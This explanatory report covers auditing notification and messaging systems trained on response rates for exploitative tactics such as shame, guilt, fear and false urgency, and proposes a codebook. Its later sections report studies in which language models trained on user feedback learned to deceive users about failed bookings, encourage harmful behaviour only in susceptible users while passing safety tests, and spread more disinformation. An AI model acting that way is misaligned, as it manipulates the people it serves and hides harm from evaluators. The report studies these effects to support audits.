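# Auditing Messaging Systems Trained on Response Rates for Exploitative Tactics Nobody Specified

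## How a messaging system learns from responses

Software now chooses, and sometimes writes, many of the notifications, emails and text messages that apps, lenders, charities and political campaigns send. Some of this software learns by recording who opens, clicks, pays or replies, and shifting towards whatever gets more responses. A *messaging policy* is the rule that decides which message each person gets and when. If the policy is trained only on whether people react, it has a *response-rate objective*.

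A *tactic* is the means a message uses to get a response. For example, one reminder might tell a runner that the rain has stopped, while another might mention that friends have noticed the runner's absence. A tactic is *exploitative* if it gets its response from a weakness or a pressure rather than from the reader's own reasons. A response-rate objective doesn't penalize exploitative tactics, so a policy can come to depend on one that nobody at the company requested. An audit tries to establish whether that has happened, whether training caused it, and whether recipients are worse off because of it. Answering these questions requires understanding how the system learns, and most of the learning is simple enough to work through by hand.

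### Choosing, sending, observing, updating

Training adjusts the system to increase a number called the *reward*. For a notification, this is often 1 if the person opens it within a fixed time and 0 otherwise. A *bandit* is an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options, observes the reward and shifts towards the options that do better. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. The paper *contextual* (2018), which covers software for such problems, describes the set-up as a row of slot machines in a casino. The player does not know how often each machine pays, and tokens spent finding out can't be spent on the best machine so far. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes this as a balance between staying with the option that has given the highest rewards and exploring others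 that might do better.

In a messaging system, the options are usually *templates*, messages that someone wrote in advance with slots for details such as a name. The policy chooses a template and the system sends it. The system waits for the allotted time, records a 1 or a 0, and updates its estimate of that template's response rate before the next choice. If a template has been opened 50 times in 1,000 sends, its estimated response rate is 5.00%. One more send that gets an open raises the estimate to 51 in 1,001, or 5.09%.

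Always sending the template with the highest estimated response rate would be risky, because a few lucky sends could put a template ahead and keep it there. Thompson sampling, a common remedy, draws a random plausible response rate for each template and sends the one with the highest draw. The draws vary more for templates with less data, so the system keeps trying unfamiliar templates and gradually stops sending those that have clearly done worse.

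The language-learning app Duolingo has described how it uses a bandit algorithm to choose its daily practice reminders. Staff write the templates and test new ones on a small number of learners before adding them to the pool. The app used to pick templates from that pool at random. The bandit picks them based on past results, and it receives a reward when a learner completes a lesson. To build it, the engineers analysed data on about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days, and Duolingo Research has since published that data.

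Duolingo's engineers adapted the bandit in two ways. Some templates suit only certain days or certain learners, such as those who have wagered on their streak of daily practice, so the engineers compared each template only with others sent to the same type of learner. Reminders also work best when they are new, and an ordinary bandit would keep repeating the best one until it lost its effect. Duolingo's bandit instead lowered the score of any reminder the learner had seen recently, then gradually restored it.

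Duolingo reported that within weeks more learners were completing lessons more often, and that the system did especially well at bringing new learners back. In a 2020 paper describing the algorithm, Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles reported 0.5% more daily active users and 2% better retention of new users. These gains matter for an audit because they came from selection alone. Staff had written and tested every reminder, and the policy still changed what millions of people read. Duolingo's account compares templates by language (a "Time for [language]" reminder worked well for learners of Chinese and less well for learners of English) but not by tactic, so it provides no evidence that the bandit favoured guilt or shame.

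### Context, time and the choice of reward

A *contextual bandit* also uses facts about the recipient and the moment. As *A Survey on Practical Applications of Multi-Armed and Contextual Bandits* (2019) defines it, the algorithm observes a list of such facts before each choice. For a reminder, these might be the hour, the length of the person's streak and the number of recent messages they ignored.

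*Reinforcement learning* (RL) is the general name for training by reward. It includes bandits, which judge each choice by its immediate result, and also methods that judge a choice by what follows over days or weeks. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Should I send this notification?*, used such a method at Twitter to decide whether a notification should go out at all. Their objective adds up present and future opens:

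y₀ + γy₁ + γ²y₂ + …

Each y is 1 if the person opens that notification and 0 if not, and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how much future opens count. When γ is zero, the best policy is to send every time, because any notification sent has some chance of being opened. With a larger γ, the policy also has to account for the later opens it loses by irritating people. The team used past data to estimate how a run of ignored notifications changes the chance that someone opens the next one, and built the policy on those estimates. In a live test, it sent fewer notifications than the existing system and achieved a higher open rate, while overall engagement stayed the same.

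The same method can be trained on any reward its owner picks. In the trial reported in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, reinforcement learning tailored text messages to people with diabetes, and their medication adherence improved over six months. A poorly chosen reward can train the system to work against its owner's goal. In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) examined a bandit that chose among about five push messages at a large online marketplace. Its reward was a signal available on the day of sending, while the business wanted conversions within 30 days. Users who gave the same-day signal were more likely to convert, but ranking the messages by that signal nearly reversed their ranking by conversions (a rank correlation of about −0.8), so training on it favoured the messages that converted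 worst.

Five messages are too few to make that reversal certain, and Lee and colleagues treat it as a warning sign. They do not describe the messages' wording, so there is no evidence linking the result to pressure. But the result shows that a team could check its reward in the usual way, person by person, find a healthy correlation, and still train the policy to prefer the wrong messages.

### An invented fitness app

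In an invented example, a fitness app has ten reminder templates. Eight are neutral, such as "Your 20-minute workout is ready". Two use social pressure, such as "Your friends trained today. They can see that you didn't." The reward is 1 if the recipient opens the app within two hours. Recipients respond to the neutral templates 5.0% of the time and to the social-pressure templates 5.6% of the time.

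A gap of 0.6 percentage points is too small for anyone to notice by reading through results. Whether an algorithm can detect it depends on the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a measured gap. With 25,000 sends of a neutral template and 25,000 of a pressing one, it is

√[(0.050 × 0.950 + 0.056 × 0.944) / 25,000] ≈ 0.0020,

or 0.2 percentage points. The true gap is three times that. If the two templates were really equal, chance would put the pressing one this far ahead only about once in 700 comparisons. Ten templates at 25,000 sends each make 250,000 reminders, which an app sending 50,000 a day gets through in five days.

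Suppose the measured rates match the true ones at that point. Thompson sampling would then pick a neutral template in fewer than one send in a hundred. The *selection share* of social pressure, the fraction of messages that use it, would have risen from the 20% of random choice to more than 99%. The overall response rate would have gone from 5.12% to just under 5.6%. Put in terms of 100,000 reminders, the app gains at most 480 openings and sends about 80,000 more pressing messages, or roughly 167 extra pressing messages for each extra opening. A bandit acts on which template is ahead, and once it has enough data a narrow lead moves nearly all the traffic. (A rule against repetition like Duolingo's would soften this, since two templates cannot fill every slot and stay fresh.)

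The algorithm compares ten columns of ones and zeros, and nothing in the calculation represents shame. If recipients had opened the pressing templates 4.4% of the time, the algorithm would have dropped them just as quickly.

### Four ways in for a tactic nobody requested

The fitness app illustrates *concentration*. Someone wrote the two pressing templates, and a manager may have approved them as some variety in a mixed pool, but nobody decided that they should make up almost all the messages people receive.

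With *matching*, the problem is which message goes to which recipient. "There's still time to reach today's goal" is harmless at 5 p.m., but less so at 11:40 p.m. for someone who has not missed a day in a year and cannot bear to. A contextual bandit can learn that pairing from the hour and the streak length alone, without any data on anxiety or compulsion, and a reviewer who reads the template will see nothing wrong with it.

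Not every system with "contextual" in its name can do this. Song, Hofer and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, ran a 30-day trial in which a bandit chose among four types of message: self-monitoring, the gains from exercise, the losses from inactivity, and comparison with other people. Their published formula for the expected reward of type *a*, given a person's state *X*, is

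X·β + γₐ.

γₐ is a separate number for each message type, unrelated to the discount factor in the Twitter objective. The term X·β is the same for all four types. One of the facts in *X* is a person's confidence that day about getting the planned exercise done. It raises or lowers every option equally, so it cannot change which type ranks highest. Matching messages to people requires weights that differ by message, as in the method Lee and colleagues used, which fits a separate regression for each. An auditor can learn a good deal from that one line of the model about whether a policy could have singled out susceptible people.

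The third way is *generation*, in which a language model writes the text and can introduce a tactic that was in no template. In Song and colleagues' trial, the bandit picked the type of message and GPT-4 Turbo wrote it, drawing on the participant's state and a short note about the day. The message types deliberately included loss and comparison, but nobody specified how much pressure a given message would apply. The reward was the participant's rating of the message from 1 to 5, and messages about losses averaged 2.93, compared with 3.74 for messages about gains. Training on such ratings would tend to steer a bandit away from threats of loss, but training on opens might not, since people can open a message they dislike.

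In *Generator-Mediated Bandits*, Brooks, Durham and colleagues (2025) describe a system, tested in simulation, in which the bandit chooses only the prompt given to a language model. The recipient gets whatever the model writes, so the same prompt can produce different messages on different days. The algorithm then estimates which features of the delivered text predict a response and favours the prompts that tend to produce them. If guilt raised response rates, a prompt that asks only for encouragement could be favoured because its messages use guilt more often than those from other prompts, and inspecting the prompts would not reveal this.

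The Chinese video platform Kuaishou already selects machine-written notifications by their predicted clicks. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that writes several candidates for each video in set styles, including suspense, emotion and practical use. A second model, trained on small live experiments, predicts which of two texts will get more clicks, and Kuaishou sends the winner if it also beats the existing notification. Clicks on the replaced messages rose by 14%. After the writing model was trained on successful past notifications, the suspense version won for 11.8% of videos, up from 6%, and the emotional version for 10.8%, up from 5.6%.

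Most of that apparent drift towards drama comes from the new texts beating the old ones more often overall, for 83% of videos instead of 44%. Among the winning new texts, the share using suspense rose only from 13.6% to 14.2%, and the share using emotion from 12.7% to 13.0%. The practical style grew more, from about 4% to 11%.

Bie and colleagues considered using the click predictions to train the writing model itself, but decided to use them only to choose among its drafts. Clicks are highly sensitive to celebrity names and specific numbers, and RL can amplify that sensitivity until the model produces such details whether or not the video supports them. Agrawal (2026), in the survey *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition*, warns of a similar problem, false scarcity, in which a model writes "Only 1 left!" when the warehouse is full. Agrawal also mentions a retail system that chooses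 among urgency, social proof and other appeals based on how each group of customers responded before, which would combine generation with matching.

Learning from clicks does not always have this result. *PushDualGen* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Kuaishou system whose language model trains every day on click logs. In a two-week test on about 150 million users, clicks rose by 0.43% and the rate at which users marked a video as disliked fell from 0.053% to 0.033%. In the live service, the model picks videos and can skip the text, so the result is better evidence about relevance than about wording.

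Finally, in *accumulation*, a series of messages creates pressure that no single message would. The fitness app might notify a user on Monday that a workout is ready, on Wednesday that a streak ends that night, on Thursday that two friends have finished their workouts, and on Friday that this is the last reminder. A reviewer who approved each message separately could still object to receiving all four in one week.

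Commercial tools now assemble such series automatically. In *The Creative Risk of AI-Powered Marketing*, a *Newsweek* newsletter from December 2026, Mills reports on the marketing platform Braze. Its co-founder Jon Hyman says it can build a "multi-day, multi-step, multi-channel journey" for each customer. Braze's agents experiment with message variants, delivery times and frequency, within limits that the marketing team sets. Song and colleagues tested a smaller version of the same idea. One arm of their trial gave the language model a participant's last ten interactions, including the earlier messages and their ratings, so each new message could build on what had worked before.

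A policy can learn to escalate without planning ahead. If a bandit's context includes the number of messages a person has ignored, it can learn to send something mild first and something sharper after each silence, even if it optimizes only for the next open. Planning ahead does not reliably prevent escalation either. The Twitter system withheld some notifications because ignored ones made later opens less likely. That objective does not penalize a sequence that upsets people while they keep opening the messages, however far ahead the system plans.

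## When response rates reward shame, fear and social pressure

Training on response rates moves a policy towards pressure only where pressure gets more responses than the other messages available. Researchers have tested whether it does by sending shaming, moral or gloomy messages to some people and milder ones to others, then counting who voted, clicked or paid. Others have trained language models on people's reactions, real or simulated, and examined what the models wrote afterwards. The results are mixed, but they give an auditor some idea of which tactics to look for first and how large a difference to expect.

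### Messages that people wrote

Social pressure worked most clearly in an experiment with letters about voting. In *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008) studied 180,002 households in Michigan. Before the August 2006 primary election, they sent each of four letters to about 20,000 households and sent nothing to the other 99,999. Every letter told people to do their civic duty and vote, but the letters differed in how closely they suggested people would be watched.

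| Letter | What it added to the appeal to duty | Turnout | Gain over no letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 29.7% | |
| Civic Duty | Nothing | 31.5% | 1.8 points |
| Hawthorne | Researchers would check public records to see who voted | 32.2% | 2.5 points |
| Self | The household's own voting record, with an updated chart to follow | 34.5% | 4.8 points |
| Neighbors | The neighbours' records too, with an updated chart to follow | 37.8% | 8.1 points |

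Letters that named the neighbours raised turnout more than four times as much as a plain appeal to duty. At 30 cents each, the letters naming neighbours cost $1.93 per extra vote, compared with roughly $20 for door-to-door canvassing.

A policy rewarded for votes would not need much data to find the Neighbors letter. With about 3,800 recipients of each letter, the 3.3-percentage-point gap between Self and Neighbors would equal three standard errors (treating people in the same household as independent). The invented fitness app needed 25,000 sends of each template for its gap to be that clear. However, the policy would have to wait for an election to get its reward.

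Many people who received the Neighbors letter phoned the number on it and demanded to be taken off the mailing list, a reaction that the price per vote doesn't include. Someone can be angry enough to make that call and still vote, and a policy trained to increase turnout would then be rewarded for sending the letter.

Gerber and colleagues also looked for people on whom the pressure worked especially well or badly, but found none. Its effect on the underlying tendency to vote was about the same for habitual and occasional voters. Voting history would therefore have given a contextual bandit little basis for exempting anyone. The setting may matter more than the person. The experiment took place during a quiet primary, and according to J-PAL's *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States*, the historic presidential contest of 2008 overshadowed the effect of social pressure.

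The news site Upworthy routinely showed random groups of visitors different headlines for the same story and kept the results. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests, covering 53,699 headlines and more than 205 million views. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each extra negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3% and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative, so one more negative word would raise the average rate of 1.39% to about 1.42%.

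The effect of negative words depended on the emotion. Words associated with sadness raised clicks, words associated with fear lowered them, and anger had no clear effect. Moral language also lowered clicks. Robertson and colleagues had registered a prediction that fear would raise clicks, and had expected the same of anger, partly because earlier research linked both emotions to sharing. They suggest that the results differ because people click in private but share in front of others. If so, training on the same headlines could push a policy towards fear when the reward is a share and away from it when the reward is a click.

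Counting words also misses some tactics. One losing headline in the archive gave a length of 12 minutes, then read "If You Support Our Troops, Sacrifice at Least That Much To Them". Most readers would call that a guilt appeal, but the dictionary used in the analysis scored it as positive because it contains the word "support". An auditor can therefore learn about negative words from the Upworthy results, but only indirectly about guilt or shame.

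The finding about negative words looks solid. Matias (2024), who helped publish the archive, reported that 22% of its tests may not have assigned visitors at random, probably because a web cache served everyone the same headline until it refreshed. But Robertson and colleagues reran their analysis without the suspect tests and got nearly identical results. A second team studied 24,333 pairs of headlines from the same archive and also found that negative emotion words raised clicks.

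A milder kind of social pressure did best in a debt experiment in Colombia. Barboni, Cárdenas and de Roux (2022), in *Behavioral Messages and Debt Repayment*, worked with a large bank and 7,063 of its clients who were behind on a loan or card, typically by less than a week. The bank sent each client one of six texts every week until they paid, except for a control group that got none. Over the first five weeks, the control group was late 59% of the time. Getting a text cut that by 2.3 percentage points.

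The most effective text told clients that "8 out of 10 Colombians pay their loans on time" and invited them to join that group, which cut lateness by about 4.5 points. A text about the peace of mind that comes from doing one's duty cut it by about 2.7. A plain reminder about interest on late payments had almost no effect, and there was no reliable effect from an appeal to mutual trust or a description of the bank's socially responsible investments. With about 1,000 clients per text, the ranking is not very secure. The social-norm text's advantage over the plain reminder was significant only at the 10% level, and it was not clearly more effective than the text about duty.

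Barboni and colleagues framed all six texts positively, so none threatened or shamed anyone. A bandit choosing among them would probably have settled on the comparison with other Colombians, which is informative if the figure is true but also puts some pressure on the reader. Effects differed among clients in ways that the average doesn't show and that would matter to an auditor. Clients with higher credit scores and unsecured loans responded most. Among clients in the lowest fifth by income, the texts about the bank's investments *increased* lateness. In a second experiment, with 8,019 clients who were up to date, none of the messages had any effect.

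### Debt collection, where optimization cut the pressure

*When Less Is More?* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) studied debt collectors who had harsher tactics available. Collectors of small loans usually follow a strict sequence of "harsh" actions, such as telling a borrower's social contacts about the missed payment. The team applied deep reinforcement learning to detailed collection records, using a neural network to estimate the value of each action, and compared the resulting strategy with the usual one.

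The optimized strategy used harsh actions less often as a by-product of collecting more effectively. The reduction was 49.05% when the algorithm treated each instalment separately and 60.19% when it optimized over the whole loan. The whole-loan version also generally recovered more money than the instalment-level version or common collection strategies. *Personalizing Debt Collections* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by the same team, reported 63.39% fewer collection actions of all kinds and a recovery rate 8.11% higher, and its field experiment supported the method's economic value.

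The starting point explains part of this. A fixed sequence applies harsh actions to many borrowers who would have paid after a simple reminder, and an optimizer can cut those actions without losing anything. The size of the cut therefore depends on the practice it replaced, so an auditor needs to compare the new policy with random choice as well as with past practice. Suppose collectors used harsh actions in 60% of cases, the new policy uses them in 30%, and they make up a fifth of the available options. Choosing at random would use them in 20% of cases, so the new policy uses them half as often as collectors did but 50% more often than random choice would.

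Pressure can also fail. *Angry Borrowers* (2021), a study of privacy infringement and social pressure in a loan market, concluded that angered borrowers retaliated by defaulting. Men and borrowers with better credit reacted more strongly. The reaction came mostly while the collection practice was new and borrowers probably did not expect it, so it may fade as people get used to it. By contrast, Brusa, Luo and Fang found in *The Power of Non-Monetary Incentive* that a social incentive did affect repayment on a Chinese peer-to-peer lending platform when borrowers heard about it through a credible announcement. Ex-post reminders and financial punishment were largely ineffective.

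Finally, pressure may work and still cost too much. If the reward is profit, a harsh action beats a mild one only when

Δp × V > c

where Δp is how much it raises the chance of payment, V is what the payment is worth and c is what the harsh action costs beyond the mild one. Take an instalment of $100 and a harsh call that raises the chance of payment by 2 percentage points. The call brings in $2 on average. If it takes 50 cents of staff time and carries a 3% chance of losing a customer whose future business is worth $80, it costs $2.90, and a profit-maximizing policy drops it. A policy trained only on whether people pay has no c in its objective. It would keep the call for any Δp above zero.

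Even in the results from Yang and colleagues, the pressure did not fall evenly. The loan-level strategy took very few actions early in a loan and became harsher towards the end. The optimized strategies beat the collectors' original, intense strategy only for borrowers from good socio-economic backgrounds, and which one worked better depended on whether those borrowers missed early or late instalments. The intense strategy worked better for everyone else. A lender that applied these results could report a large fall in harsh treatment overall while still pressing its poorer customers as hard as before.

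Other lenders have deployed RL. In randomized live tests at the Bank of Shanghai, the method in *Adversarial Conservative Alternating Q-Learning* raised the recovery rate on credit-card debt by at least 6%. An auditor could not tell from the recovery rate alone whether collection became gentler or harsher, and would have to look at the actions taken.

### Models that write the messages

Meta has tested a text-writing model on a very large live audience. Its advertising tool suggests variations on the text an advertiser has written, and Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained the underlying model on clicks. They first collected pairs of past ads that were identical except for their text and trained a *reward model*, which scores a text by how well it is likely to do. They then used RL to adjust the writing model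 so as to increase

score − β × (distance from the original model) − α × length

The second term penalizes the model for drifting too far from the way it wrote before training, and β sets how heavily. The team added the third term because training tended to make the ads too long. The model wrote long ads because they scored well, although nobody had asked for them. Length is easy to notice and measure, so the engineers could penalize it. Training could introduce guilt or false urgency in the same way, and engineers would need a way to measure each tactic before they could penalize it.

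In a ten-week trial in early 2024, Jiang and colleagues randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either this model or an earlier one that imitated a selected set of ads. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with the click-trained model, at roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%, and advertisers using it created 18.5% more variations. Advertisers chose which texts to run, so people screened the model's output before audiences saw it. The trial measured clicks and numbers of variations, not tactics, so it does not show whether the more successful texts were clearer, more useful or pushier.

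El and Zou (*Moloch's Bargain*, 2025) examined message content using simulated audiences. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the winners. A second also taught it to predict what the audience thought of each message. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check new messages for misrepresentation, disinformation, populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

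The trained models usually won more of their head-to-head contests. Harmful content also increased in nine out of ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.7% of posts to 4.8% under the second method. Populist rhetoric in its campaign statements, the category closest to fear and social pressure, rose from 26.7% to about 30%. In one example, a vague description of a candidate as a defender of the Constitution became a warning about the "radical progressive left's assault" on it.

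Several percentages in the paper look more dramatic than the underlying rates. For example, a 14% rise in misrepresentation is a change from 2.3% to 2.6% of Llama's sales pitches. If each rate comes from one message for each of the 1,024 test products, that is an increase from about 23 pitches to 27, which would often happen by chance. Qwen's disinformation rose from about 17 posts to 49, which would very rarely happen by chance. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but these figures come from different models, Llama and Qwen respectively.

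The exception among the ten was Llama's social media posts, which won more contests after training but contained less disinformation, down from 7.8% to 5.5%. Llama's disinformation rate had started much higher than Qwen's. With the same objective and audience, the rate moved in opposite directions in the two models, so a finding about one model gives an auditor only weak evidence about another.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would single out susceptible people. Their models held conversations instead of sending notifications, but they were also rewarded for users' reactions, in this case a simulated thumbs up or down. The main experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to simulated users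 and was then trained on their ratings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model learned to encourage users who wanted support for drug use or violence. In another, it learned to tell users that their booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed.

The team then made most users harder to exploit. In the therapy-like setting, only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, and the rest rewarded sound advice. Background details described the 2% as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and give the others appropriate advice, even when the descriptions did not say that anyone was gullible. This is the *matching* described earlier, except that the model also writes the messages. An auditor who samples a few hundred ordinary recipients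 could easily miss it.

Standard safety tests also missed the harmful behaviour. The team ran published tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, and the trained models often scored the same as the original model. When 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference in scores. Mixing general safety data into the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up three quarters of the total.

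In some settings, it helped to have a second model filter out harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the model began to talk people out of booking instead, asking, for example, whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. The users still had no ticket, and the filter had more trouble recognizing the new behaviour. An auditor who finds that a company has filtered out one tactic should check what has replaced it.

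Williams and colleagues saw similar increases in harmful behaviour with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The larger doubt is that language models played the users, and the researchers deliberately gave them prompts that led some of them to reward harmful answers. The researchers describe one of their four settings, in which users have a good experience after taking a harmful action, as unrealistic. They did not train on real users because of the cost and the ethical problems, but they cite a study by Wen and colleagues that found similar effects with human raters in lower-stakes tasks.

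Simulated audiences also have fewer ways to object. El and Zou's simulated audience had to choose one of two messages, whereas a real recipient can ignore both, mute the sender or delete the app. El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This supports the claim that the sales gains carry over to human readers, but does not test whether misrepresentation caused them. The simulations show that training can find a weakness when one exists and the input reveals it, but not how many real people have that weakness or how many would leave before the model learned to use it.

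The live results from Kuaishou's later notification system and from Song and colleagues' exercise messages were more reassuring. Both audiences could express displeasure, although only Song's trial used that reaction as the reward.

### What decides the direction

A system can only use tactics that are in its *pool of options*. The system in *Reinforcement Learning for Debt Pricing* (2025), which a large financial institution has deployed to recover overdue debt, chooses discounts, so it cannot learn to telephone a borrower's relatives. An auditor can read the whole pool when a policy selects from templates, but not when a model writes its own messages, because the pool is then anything the model might say. The training method affects how much of that pool the model explores. Jiang and colleagues trained their ad-writing model in a single round on past ads. They note that repeated training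 on the results of its own ads could help it discover new formats. This would also give it more chances to discover new forms of pressure.

The cost of an action affects what a system learns only if someone includes it in the reward. *Optimizing collection processes using conservative Q-learning* does this for debt collection by subtracting an estimate of the profit a lender would lose if the customer left, and it tests several sizes of penalty. The equivalent for a voter mailing would be a penalty for every request to be removed from the list. Push notifications cost almost nothing to send, so without such a penalty even a tiny gain in opens is enough to justify one that pressures the recipient.

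The *reward window*, the time a system waits before recording whether a message worked, can also affect how well the message appears to work. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese lender that randomly assigned some late borrowers to automated callers for the first five days and others to human callers throughout. By day five, the automated callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount. Humans then took over all the cases, and the gap shrank to 2 points by day ten and 0.8 points by day thirty. It barely narrowed over the following 11 months. In each of the next 12 months, borrowers first called by a machine were also 1 to 2 points more likely to pay late.

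A five-day window would have recorded a gap 15 times as large as the one at day thirty and missed the subsequent late payments. Choi and colleagues compared callers rather than tactics, but their result shows that a first contact can affect behaviour for a year. But a longer window does not always favour gentler tactics. The human callers, who were better at extracting promises to pay, stayed ahead throughout. Yang and colleagues' loan-level strategy was harsher late in the loan than their instalment-level strategy, which generally avoided harsh actions.

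The *share of susceptible recipients* matters most when a policy has to treat everyone alike. Suppose a tactic raises the response rate by g among a susceptible share s of recipients and lowers it by l among the rest. Using it on everyone pays only if

s × g > (1 − s) × l

If 2% of recipients are susceptible to a tactic, using it on everyone raises the response rate only when g, the gain per susceptible recipient, is more than 49 times l, the loss per other recipient. Most tactics would fall short of that, and the policy would drop them. A policy that can recognize the 2% can use the tactic on them alone and gain from any g above zero. The bandit in Song and colleagues' trial had to rank its message types the same way for everyone, while the model that Williams and colleagues trained could single people out.

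## Defining an exploitative tactic so that auditors agree

Before an auditor can count how often a policy uses shame or fear, coders have to decide which messages use them, following a written set of rules called a *codebook*. The auditor should write and date the codebook before seeing which messages the policy sends most often. Once it's known that one template gets most of the traffic, the auditor may stretch the definition of guilt to include it, and the company may argue for excluding it.

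The wording of a definition can greatly change an audit's result. The invented fitness app's policy ended up sending its two social-pressure templates more than 99% of the time. If its codebook had counted only explicit threats as social pressure, "They can see that you didn't" would not have qualified, and the measured share would have been zero.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

Most accounts of manipulation concern human manipulators. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) considers systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it. It finds that definitions of manipulation draw on the concepts of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Some of these are more useful than others for coding messages.

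A system has an *incentive* to do something if doing it raises the reward in training. One way to look for incentives is to draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. If a path runs from the system's action through a person's state of mind to the reward, the system has an incentive to influence that state of mind. For a workout reminder, one path runs from the message to a feeling of shame to an opened app. Another runs from the message to remembering a planned workout, so the system also has an incentive to inform people. An incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, since a system may have too little data or training to learn it. Language models can also pick up manipulative phrasing from their training text, even if no reward favours it.

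*Intent* is harder to transfer to software. Carroll and colleagues use the word for a system that can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective, and they add that this implies nothing about a mind. They describe a test by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner in which, roughly, a system intended an action if it took the action, had alternatives, and expected none of them to do better. The fitness app's bandit passes this test whenever it sends the template with the highest estimated response rate. Ashton's definition also requires that the system can observe the result and foresees that its action will cause it. The bandit records and predicts opens but has no measure of shame, so by Ashton's definition it can intend the open without intending the shame.

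A codebook works better if it defines tactics without reference to intent. The audit can instead check whether the policy picks a tactic systematically, meaning more often than it would under the *random baseline*, where every message allowed for a person is equally likely to be sent. Intent still matters when deciding who is responsible. In Baron's account, which Carroll and colleagues cite, a human manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. That would fit a company that trains its policy on message opens and never reads the most successful messages.

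*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Some philosophers treat it as the main difference between manipulation and persuasion. Recipients of a shaming message can read its wording, but they can't see that a policy chose it because people like them tend to respond. A codebook that required each message to be covert would exclude most appeals to shame and guilt, so it is better to record covertness as a property of the whole system.

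Coders can't judge *harm* from a message alone. On one definition that Carroll and colleagues review, an action harms people if they would have been better off on balance without it. Establishing that requires an experiment that compares recipients' outcomes.

Research on *dark patterns*, interface designs that trick or pressure users, has usually treated intent as essential. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, call intent to deceive or manipulate central to the definition because it separates dark patterns from accidental bad design. An older definition covers cases where designers "knowingly confuse users" or manipulate them. Under either definition, a company could deny intent by saying that its staff wrote a varied set of reminders and the algorithm selected which ones to send.

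Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, dropped the requirement of intent for language models because outsiders often can't tell whether a developer planned a behaviour or it arose in training. Their definition covers manipulative or deceptive strategies, "whether intentional or emergent", that steer people towards things they might not otherwise believe or do. This suits an audit, but without intent as a criterion, the codebook's rules need to separate a tactic from clumsy writing by what is in the message.

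### Five tactics and their near misses

Coders can't observe whether a reader responds because of pressure or for their own reasons, so they need a test they can apply to the text. One test is to delete the part that applies pressure and see what remains. "Registration closes at midnight, don't be the one who lets the team down" still contains a useful deadline, while nothing remains of "Don't be the one who lets the team down." Both messages use guilt, but only the first also gives the reader a reason to act, and the codebook should record the presence of such a reason separately.

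The definitions below are starting points for a codebook. Each comes with a near miss, a similar-looking message that coders should not count.

| Tactic | Code it when the message… | Example | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shame | presents the reader as a lesser person for not acting | "Another day on the sofa? Some people just don't have it in them." | "You've done one of your three workouts this week." |
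| Guilt | claims or implies that the reader's inaction wrongs someone, when it doesn't or when the message inflates the wrong | "Your coach waited all evening for you." (The coach is a cartoon.) | "Sam has booked the court for 6 p.m. Can you still make it?" |
| Fear | raises a threat that is vague, exaggerated or unrelated to what the reader can do | "Ignore this and you could lose everything." | "A payment after 14 May adds a $25 late fee." |
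| False urgency | gives a deadline or shortage that is untrue, or that resets once it passes | "Last chance! Offer ends tonight." (It returns tomorrow.) | "Entries for Sunday's race close at midnight." (They do.) |
| Social pressure | makes other people's knowledge or disapproval a consequence of not acting | "Your friends trained today. They can see that you didn't." | "Three friends are running on Saturday. Want to join?" |

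Shame and guilt are easy to confuse. Cuvin and colleagues, for instance, describe "confirm-shaming" as guilt-inducing language. In this codebook, shame is about what the reader is, and guilt is about what the reader has done to someone else. A message can use both, so coders should answer yes or no for each tactic instead of choosing one label.

Coders can't identify false urgency from the text alone, since "Only 1 left!" may be true. They should mark such a message as urgent and unverified, and someone with access to stock records or the offer calendar should check the claim. Possible cases of fear and guilt sometimes need the same kind of check. For example, a lender's warning of legal action counts as fear if the lender never sues at that point, but as a near miss if it normally does.

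Consent also complicates the count. Suppose the fitness app has a "tough coach" setting, and a user who turned it on receives the sofa message. The codebook should still count the message as shame, with a note that the recipient chose the setting, so that the audit can report users who chose it separately from those who didn't. Otherwise a popular setting could make a harmless policy look exploitative, or an average could hide how the policy treats users who never chose the setting.

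### When a true norm becomes pressure

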